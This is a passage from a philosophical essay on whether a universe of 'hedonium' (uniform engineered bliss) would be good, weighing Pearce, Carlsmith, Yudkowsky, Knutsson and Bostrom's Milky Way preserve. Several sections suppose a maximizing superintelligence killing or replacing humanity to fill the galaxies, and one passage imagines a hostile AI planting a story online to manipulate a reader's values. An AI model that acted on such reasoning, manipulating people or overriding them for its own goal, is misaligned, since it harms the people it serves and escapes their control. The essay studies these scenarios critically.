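Simplicity alone also gives little reason to favor pleasure over paperclips. "Only paperclips are good" is as simple a principle as "only pleasure is good", and a paperclip is probably easier to define than a pleasure. "Nothing is good" is simpler than either. So a hedonist needs some evidence that pleasure is good before simplicity can help. Sinhababu accordingly uses simplicity as a last step. Scientists concluded that water is H<sub>2</sub>O without testing all water, because H<sub>2</sub>O was the only kind that reliable methods had revealed. He thinks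 we can likewise conclude that goodness is pleasure. But chemists agreed about which samples were water, while pluralists think friendship is another sample of goodness. If they are right, hedonism is simpler only because it leaves out data, which doesn't count in its favor.

### Accepting a universe of bliss

Some utilitarians accept that hedonium would be wonderful. J. J. C. Smart came close to this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with Bernard Williams. Smart imagined people who get intense pleasure from electrodes in their brains. He was sure only that they were contented, and hesitated to call them happy because he thought that calling people happy partly expresses approval of their state and a willingness to share it. But he also imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that others are suffering torments and takes delight in it. Smart thought this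 universe was better than an empty one, since its inhabitant enjoys himself and has nobody to harm. By that reasoning, hedonium should easily be better than a universe of paperclips, as it contains far more enjoyment and no cruelty.

Smart wasn't a moral realist. He thought basic moral principles express attitudes, and he appealed to readers who shared his general benevolence. On this view, a person can favour hedonium without believing that it is objectively good. But a critic who lacks Smart's attitude has made no factual mistake, so this defence doesn't show that people who don't share it should favour hedonium.

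Rawlette defends the same conclusion as a realist. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she says that machines that do nothing but feel pleasure seem "morally repugnant" to her at first, but she suggests that a world of maximal pleasure might be good even if human beings can't help disliking it. The host, Rob Wiblin, says he would be thrilled to hear that a server farm was producing a million times as much pleasure as the best experience he has ever had. He admits that it helps to imagine a being that can tell him how wonderful it feels, since it is harder to empathize with a row of silent computers.

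Carlsmith, who isn't a hedonist, has also criticized people who sneer at hedonium. He writes that to anyone who could experience it, such pleasure would seem like "something of sublimity and energy and boundlessness", not like a laboratory rat on a heroin drip. Rawlette gives a theoretical reason for judging the pleasure as someone experiencing it would. She says that how good a state of affairs is depends on the feelings it contains, not on the feelings people get when they think about it, so a reader's disgust at hedonium doesn't make it any worse.

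This is a good answer to someone who treats disgust as proof. But the objection to hedonium is that it lacks things, and imagining an experience from the inside is a poor way to notice what it lacks. A mother having a blissful dream may have forgotten that she has children. Nothing seems to be missing while she dreams, but once awake she wouldn't agree to dream forever. Imagining the experience does count in favour of hedonium over paperclips, since a universe of paperclips contains no experience to imagine.

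Some present-day advocates say that hedonium is what people already want, so defending it requires no appeal to objective value. They think we confuse good experiences with the things that usually accompany them. For example, a family may drive to a different lake every summer because a new lake is more fun. If the old lake would be just as much fun this year, it is less obvious why they should go to a new one. These advocates also argue more generally that everything that matters about a situation shows up in somebody's experience, so its worth must be the sum of the worth of the separate experiences in it.

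The conclusion doesn't follow, even if only experiences matter. Anyone who knew every experience in the universe would also know which ones were alike, so a person could care about how alike they are without caring about anything outside experience. MacAskill's saturation view, for example, gives less and less weight to further experiences of the same type.

### Pearce's two kinds of paradise

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, distinguishes two futures that both sides tend to confuse. His *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* contrasts the uniform bliss that a utilitronium shockwave would spread through space with life "animated by gradients of intelligent bliss". In the second, people would keep their memories, values and relationships, but their moods would vary between degrees of happiness. If experience today runs from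 −10 to +10 on an invented scale, theirs might run from 70 to 100. A fall from 95 to 75 could warn them that something was wrong, as pain does now, but they would still feel better than anyone has ever felt.

Pearce thinks that almost everyone finds the shockwave unappealing partly because it would destroy the self. He questions whether this should bother us, since people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy goes on too long or that they lose their sense of personal identity while it lasts. He asks why anyone would want a far greater ecstasy to stop if it could last forever. One answer is that people who enjoy losing their sense of self for a minute expect to regain it. Similarly, most of us like falling asleep but would be alarmed to learn that we would never wake up.

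Pearce thinks even strict classical utilitarians should work toward the gradients for the foreseeable future. A mind that feels equally good whatever happens can't respond to problems, so uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, and a civilization needs intelligence to look after itself. But in the long run, he thinks classical utilitarianism seems to require converting all accessible matter, including people and animals. He suggests it may be more dangerous to intelligent life than negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. A negative utilitarian's work would be finished once nobody suffered, while a classical utilitarian would always have more matter to convert.

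Pearce proposes a compromise that he calls inelegant but effective. The shockwave would start outside the region where people live, leaving them a tiny island of intelligent happiness within a universe of utilitronium. He expects few objections, because most people wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon. That is probably true, but some of them might care a great deal about the other galaxies, which could have held art, science and other people.

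Pearce's distinction matters because much of what makes engineered bliss attractive, such as being able to love people and understand things while feeling wonderful, belongs only to the gradients. A pluralist could welcome that future enthusiastically. An advocate of hedonium has to defend a future that contains only the feeling. Pearce thinks utilitronium can motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser" who is drawn to its simplicity.

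### Two standards for "better"

People who argue about hedonium often mean different things by "better". In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, says morality is about what is fair, just, freedom-promoting, life-preserving, happiness-creating and so on, together with what these starting values would become with better knowledge and reflection. On this view, moral claims can be true or false, and whole societies can be mistaken, since slave-owners might have rejected slavery if they had known more and thought harder. But most possible minds wouldn't care about morality. A superintelligence could understand what people mean by "better" and still go on making paperclips, or hedonium, without being wrong about any fact.

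On this account, happiness is one part of what "better" refers to. If hedonium still ranked near the bottom by all human values after every improvement in knowledge and reflection, it couldn't be the best future, because "best" would have no other meaning. A realist hedonist uses "best" for something that all of humanity could misjudge forever, so human values are at most evidence about what is good, and perhaps poor evidence.

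Suppose people, on reflection, would value the richest varied future at 1 and hedonium at 0.001. Suppose also that hedonium contains sixty times as much pleasure as the varied future, so a scale measuring only pleasure gives hedonium 1 and the varied future about 0.017. Both sets of numbers can be correct. The critic's claim that hedonium is nearly worthless by human lights is therefore compatible with the realist's claim that hedonium is best in fact, as long as "in fact" doesn't itself mean "by human lights". Proving one claim neither refutes nor establishes the other.

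Yudkowsky still has to show that human reflection leads somewhere definite, and that it leads away from hedonium. One of the people who pressed him on this said he was unsure which moral premises to accept in the first place, and that this seemed to be what most people meant by moral uncertainty. He also asked what would happen if human reflection had no coherent direction. Yudkowsky conceded that if moral change had been a random walk, he would have to reconsider calling it progress.

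The same exchange includes a way to tell insight from manipulation, which matters if reading Sinhababu or Pearce changes someone's mind. The questioner imagined a hostile AI planting a story online to change his values for its own purposes, and asked what would be wrong with that if the story moved him. The reply was that the AI might have told him something false or given him a one-sided account. Even if it hadn't, the change would be suspect if almost all the other moral arguments he could have heard would have led him to reject the new values. By that test, a conversion to hedonism counts as insight only if people would arrive at it by many different routes.

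The realist has more to prove, namely that there is a standard of value that doesn't depend on human attitudes, that only pleasure meets it, and that pleasure's value adds up across any number of identical minds. The realist should also explain why anyone would care. Rawlette worries that if morality rests only on preferences, there is nothing to say to someone who doesn't care about the poor. But that person could agree that the suffering of the poor is objectively bad and still keep his money. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could accept Sinhababu's argument that goodness is pleasure and keep making paperclips. A realist who admits this has to agree with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence won't pursue bliss just because bliss is best.

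## Is the trouble the bliss, or one value taking everything?

A machine that pursued bliss would start in a world that already had people. As Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy*, it would have the same reason as a paperclip maximizer to take them apart for their atoms. So would a machine that made "Fun", Yudkowsky's word for what he hopes people will fill the future with.

The AI in the village of a hundred people could instead score lives by everything a pluralist cares about, including friendship, discovery, beauty and freedom. Suppose the villagers' lives score 400 points a second, while newly designed people with closer friendships and sharper minds would score 4,000 on the same power supply. The AI would subtract points for the villagers' lost freedom, but the newcomers' greater freedom would soon make up for the loss. If the AI's only goal is to maximize the total score, it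 will kill the villagers.

Anyone who rejects hedonium because the machine making it would kill everybody is objecting to maximizing rather than to bliss. The same objection applies to a machine that maximizes friendship.

An absolute rule against killing would stop all these machines. Many people hold a weaker rule, which allows killing when the stakes are high enough. Carlsmith notes that this rule has trouble with hedonium too. Suppose you may kill one innocent person only to secure a benefit worth a million lives. Killing 8 billion people would then require a benefit worth 8 million billion lives. Twenty billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each contain 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars. If the hedonium around each star were worth one life, the benefit would be 250,000 times what the rule requires.

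### Replacing everyone

Philosophers usually raise this kind of problem against negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) examines the most common version, that a negative utilitarian who could kill everyone would have a duty to do it. The people who make this argument are often classical utilitarians, and Knutsson replies that their own theory is open to arguments at least as persuasive.

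In a case called Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every sentient being on the planet and replace them with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. This would slightly increase total well-being, so classical utilitarianism implies that the killing is right. In Suboptimal Paradise, suffering has already ended, but someone can still raise the total a little by killing and replacing everyone. Classical utilitarianism can also recommend killing without replacement if the future would otherwise contain more pain than pleasure.

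Knutsson's replacements could be people much like us but a little happier, rather than hedonium. If the present population has a million units of well-being and the new one would have a million and one, the theory implies that replacing us is better. The same follows for a pluralist who counts friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure, and who thinks the right act is always the one with the largest total.

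One could reply that it matters how often a theory recommends killing everyone. A negative utilitarian would end a paradise whose inhabitants all wanted to go on living if there was even a tiny chance that one of them would someday suffer badly. A classical utilitarian would end it only if something better could take its place. This is a real difference, but it wouldn't protect the inhabitants from a classical utilitarian superintelligence that knew how to create something better.

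Utilitarians can also say that in practice they would never try to replace everybody. Other people would resist, and a movement known to favour the idea would lose allies it needs. Utilitarians therefore do better by committing in advance to leave others alone. Knutsson answers by imagining a dictator so powerful that nobody's resistance matters. The practical reply is weakest when the agent is that powerful, as the AI that builds hedonium always is.

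The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that we should rejoice with those who, he hopes, will one day take our place in the universe. One can share that hope without wanting anyone to make the replacement happen sooner.

A variant of Knutsson's case leaves out the coercion. In it, nearly all human beings have become utilitarians and settled the galaxies when someone invents a way to replace people with beings who enjoy greater well-being. The settlers step aside voluntarily. Many people find this much less repugnant, since the settlers act on their own beliefs and force nobody. A pluralist will still think the settlers have made a terrible mistake if the replacements are hedonium, but may have no complaint if they are wiser and kinder people with longer friendships.

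### Being nice to aliens

Carlsmith asks what makes decent people different from either maximizer. He uses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow-moving aliens who have something like factory farming. Fridman would want to change their society and might be able to overpower them, but he and Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't just slaughter them all to escape.

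According to Carlsmith, a nice person gives other people's preferences some weight of their own. The aliens' wish not to die is by itself a reason not to kill them, though stronger reasons might outweigh it. This is different from caring about their welfare. A pleasure-maximizing AI is in one sense perfectly benevolent, because it cares about the villagers' pleasure exactly as much as anyone else's. But it isn't nice, because it gives no weight to their wish to live, except insofar as dying would mean less pleasure.

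Carlsmith doesn't think only preferences matter. He rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which aims only at satisfying everyone's preferences, because of what it implies about sadists, paperclip maximizers and people who might never exist.

He also distinguishes wanting people to respect one another's boundaries from wanting to control what others do within their own. A liberal puts up with a neighbour's noise music or stamp collection, whereas a classical utilitarian, at least in theory, objects to both because they aren't hedonium. Theories that value beauty or complexity can be just as intrusive, since they too judge the whole world, including what people do within their own boundaries.

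Carlsmith imagines Fridman waking up instead among peaceful aliens who make paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, and perhaps move to another planet. He observes that Yudkowsky often uses cases of serious harm when he wants people to see the appeal of interfering. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, the aliens eat their own conscious children, which is a much better reason to intervene than aliens using land for something dull.

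Some readers of Carlsmith disagree with how he separates utilitarianism from liberalism. Roger Dearnaley argues that utilitarianism already includes liberalism, because a society's "utility" includes what all its members want, and most of them want to do as they like at home. This is a fair defence of preference-based utilitarianism, but it doesn't help someone who wants hedonium, because a theory that counts only pleasure gives that preference no weight.

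Another reader, who posts as tailcalled, doubts that boundaries are clear enough to rely on. Parents make their children go to school and get vaccinated, and it's hard to explain why that is acceptable but abuse isn't without talking about harm. This reader also points out that someone could manufacture enormous numbers of the simplest being that has boundaries worth respecting. A rule meant to prevent tiling could therefore lead to a kind of tiling, with space full of minimal rights-holders whom nobody may disturb. Carlsmith concedes that the ethic is unsettled. He doesn't know, for instance, whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers.

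### When the paperclip lovers win peacefully

Carlsmith's law-abiding paperclip lovers start as a minority, but they are smarter and better coordinated than everyone else. Through honest work, they make the whole society richer and gradually come to own most of its wealth, without threatening anybody. The rest of humanity keeps backyards that are vast by today's standards, and nearly all the remaining galaxies become paperclips.

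Carlsmith thinks this would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", but a very different kind of bad outcome from murder. He compares it to one country beating another to a piece of uninhabited land, and adds that distant galaxies don't belong to humanity in any meaningful sense. The losers could reasonably compete for the galaxies, but not treat the winners as invaders.

We can now change the pattern and the method separately.

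| What fills the galaxies | If its makers kill everyone first | If its makers buy the galaxies lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Mass murder, for something worthless | A waste of nearly everything |
| Hedonium | Mass murder, for whatever bliss alone is worth | Whatever bliss alone is worth |
| Rich, varied lives | Mass murder, for something of great value | Something of great value |

In the middle column, every maximizer does wrong, even one with excellent values. In the right-hand column nobody has been wronged, yet the three futures still differ enormously. So the objection to one value taking everything by force can't replace the older objection that hedonium is empty. Someone who drops the claim that hedonium lacks value and objects only that its makers are dangerous has no reason to regret the lawful version.

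Carlsmith says that a civilization could respect property and pass its laws democratically, yet still lose love, joy and even consciousness. The people who care about these things need enough power to protect them.

### One person's paradise

The bottom row of the table assumes that people agree about which lives are rich. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) applies alignment writers' arguments about AIs to human beings and asks who isn't a paperclipper.

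Yudkowsky has suggested that small changes to an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value of the universe an AI built from it. But human beings differ in small ways too. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or one in which everybody lived in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky calls worthless. If they would still want these futures after careful reflection, they are effectively paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

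Yudkowsky could hope that reflection would change their minds. Carlsmith calls convergence among people a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has defended so far. He quotes two reasons that alignment researchers give for pessimism about AIs. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be messy collections of improvised parts, whose final goals depend on accidents in how they reorganize themselves. Yudkowsky says that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a utility function. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans. Two people's values start out much closer than a person's and an AI's, but nobody has shown how close they need to be to converge.

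Even hedonists might disagree with each other. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different definitions of the best pleasure, which he calls hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. Each faction might regard the other's universe as wasted.

How much a universe of hedonium-2 would be worth to the first faction depends on how the definitions differ. If its minds feel half as much pleasure per joule by the first faction's measure, it is worth half as much as their ideal, which is far more than a universe of paperclips. If hedonium-2 includes circuits that the first faction thinks feel nothing, it could be worth nothing to them. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a related point about Yudkowsky's examples, that boredom, contact with reality and consciousness are rather particular things to change. Removing consciousness entirely, for example, is a large change.

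If the argument applied to every small difference in values, only I could safely rule the universe, because nobody else's values exactly match mine. And since my own values may change slightly by next week, perhaps after I read a book, I would have to take over now. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks it's a reason to re-examine the premises.

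Two of those premises are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. Carlsmith uses "value fragility" for the claim that when two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimized very hard for one agent's values will be worth little to the other. "Extremely non-convergent reflection" is the claim that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still differ at least somewhat after they reflect. If both are true, the result is what he calls "real-world divergence", where your neighbour's ideal future would probably be worth little to you.

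Carlsmith doubts all three. He suspects that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values, which would make extremely non-convergent reflection false. Value fragility has clear exceptions. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be delighted with a universe shaped by someone who wants as many as possible, though not the other way round. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be content with a universe of staples or rocks. When Carlsmith tries to picture the ideal futures of various people, he wouldn't be surprised if they were pretty great by his own standards.

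Niceness also makes values less fragile, because an agent who gives your preferences some weight will leave room for them. This works best if what you want takes few resources. A mildly considerate hedonist who ruled the universe could easily spare you a house, a garden and the company of your friends, but mild consideration wouldn't be enough if you wanted every galaxy full of art.

Yudkowsky's Fun is open to the same objection as everyone else's ideal. On the figures used earlier, hedonium yields sixty times as much pleasure as a richly varied future, so a strict hedonist would value the varied future at less than 2 percent of the best possible one. She could compare it to a universe of paperclips with as much justification as her critics have for comparing hedonium to one. Both complaints have the same form, so the form alone can't settle who is right. To show that hedonium is worse than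 Fun, her critics have to say what hedonium lacks and why that matters.

### Nobody as dictator

Carlsmith argues that much of the trouble comes from imagining that somebody will control everything. Suppose Ann and Ben each value their own ideal universe at 1 and the other's at 0.001. If they toss a coin for all the galaxies, each has an expected value of about 0.5. If they divide the galaxies equally, each is certain to get about 0.5, or more if their values level off as resources grow. Dividing the galaxies also removes any reason to fight over who tosses the coin.

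Carlsmith points out that human societies have never had a shared utility function, and that people live together partly because no one has the power to make the universe exactly as they want it. One commenter on his essay adds that the world's population has grown to 8 billion, nearly all with somewhat different values, and that this has probably left each of us better off than we'd be among 800 million. The commenter thinks an argument against powerful strangers would be flawed if it also condemned ordinary population growth.

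The comparison has limits, because newborn humans don't have the power to take everything. Carlsmith also warns that several rulers aren't automatically better than one. If a hundred machines divide space between them and each makes a different kind of stationery, the result is more varied than a universe of paperclips but no more valuable.

### One galaxy kept back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a way to share the universe with hedonists. We would let almost everything, including a hundred billion other galaxies, become hedonium except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". Humans and animals could build civilizations there that lasted for billions of years. David Pearce's island of intelligent happiness is the same idea on a smaller scale.

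The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the compromise "astonishing" and explains when anyone could offer it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true, and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover this and be moved to act on it, a superintelligence would turn us into hedonium whatever goal its designers had given it, and there would be nobody to bargain with. If the theory is true but doesn't compel every intelligent agent, the designers can still choose the AI's values. They then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe, and the reserve would achieve nearly all of what is best for the universe while sparing humanity. Häggström (2014) had already discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, under the subtitle "The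 Milky Way preserve".

A utilitarian can say that the reserve gives up only one part in a hundred billion of the attainable bliss. If refusing would start a conflict with more than a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of losing everything, a strict utilitarian should gladly hand over the Milky Way. This argument is strong as long as other people have some power to resist. An AI that faced no opposition would gain nothing from the bargain. If value is simply the sum of pleasure, reserving a hundred billion stars for 8 billion people wastes a great deal of bliss, however small a fraction of the total it is.

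One reader of the EA Forum post about hedonic utilitarians and the long-term future favours a pluralist theory of well-being and shares many of the post's worries about hedonism, but he is optimistic about actual hedonists in the effective altruism movement. They know their theory might be wrong, so he expects they wouldn't replace wonderfully rich lives with a bland universe of hedonium. The reply was that the worry concerned hypothetical people who really would optimize for pleasure, and that it's an open question how closely anyone resembles them.

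He may well be right about the people. But uncertainty alone doesn't protect rich lives. A hedonist might, for example, be 60 percent confident in hedonism and 40 percent confident in pluralism. Suppose she scores the best future on each theory as 1 and thinks that on both theories value grows in proportion to resources. In expectation, a galaxy of hedonium is then worth roughly 0.6 of a galaxy's maximum value, and a galaxy of rich lives roughly 0.4. If she maximizes expected value, she will turn every galaxy, including ours, into hedonium.

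The result changes if pluralist value levels off, so that one flourishing galaxy already achieves half of what is possible. She then gains 0.2 in expectation by sparing the Milky Way and loses less than one part in a hundred billion. She would keep the reserve even if she were almost certain of hedonism. All this assumes that the two theories can share a scale, which philosophers dispute. She might also reject this calculation and give each theory a share of the galaxies according to how likely she thinks it is. Her doubt alone doesn't preserve the rich lives in either case, since the first also depends on value levelling off and the second on a rule for dividing the galaxies.

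A pluralist whose values level off in this way has little reason to object to Bostrom's compromise. People get the Milky Way, with more than twelve stars for each person now alive, and the rest goes to something that is probably better than nothing. For a pluralist whose values don't level off, the reserve hardly matters, and the charge still applies to everything outside it. If a galaxy of hedonium is worth a thousandth of a galaxy put to its best use, the whole arrangement is worth about a thousandth of the best future, and the Milky Way contributes only a hundred-millionth as much value as the hedonium.

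In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argues against giving AIs with different values a large part of the universe before we know what is right. Our descendants might work on moral philosophy for millions of years, reach a definite answer, and find that they control only a small fraction of what they need. If we wait, we can still hand over galaxies later. The same caution would apply to hedonium, since it contains no one who could reconsider the decision. Carlsmith replies that a small group of programmers could use this reasoning to give themselves all the power first and decide about everyone else later. Wei Dai answers that such a group would provoke conflict from the start, and that small groups trying to solve morality alone have a poor record.

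A pluralist could also reverse Bostrom's offer, keeping a hundred billion galaxies for rich and varied lives and giving the hedonists the Milky Way to fill with bliss. By a strict hedonist's reckoning, the happiness in those lives would amount to less than 2 percent of what was possible, and the Milky Way would add almost nothing. The offer would be generous by the standards of the original proposal, but the hedonist would still consider nearly all of the universe wasted.
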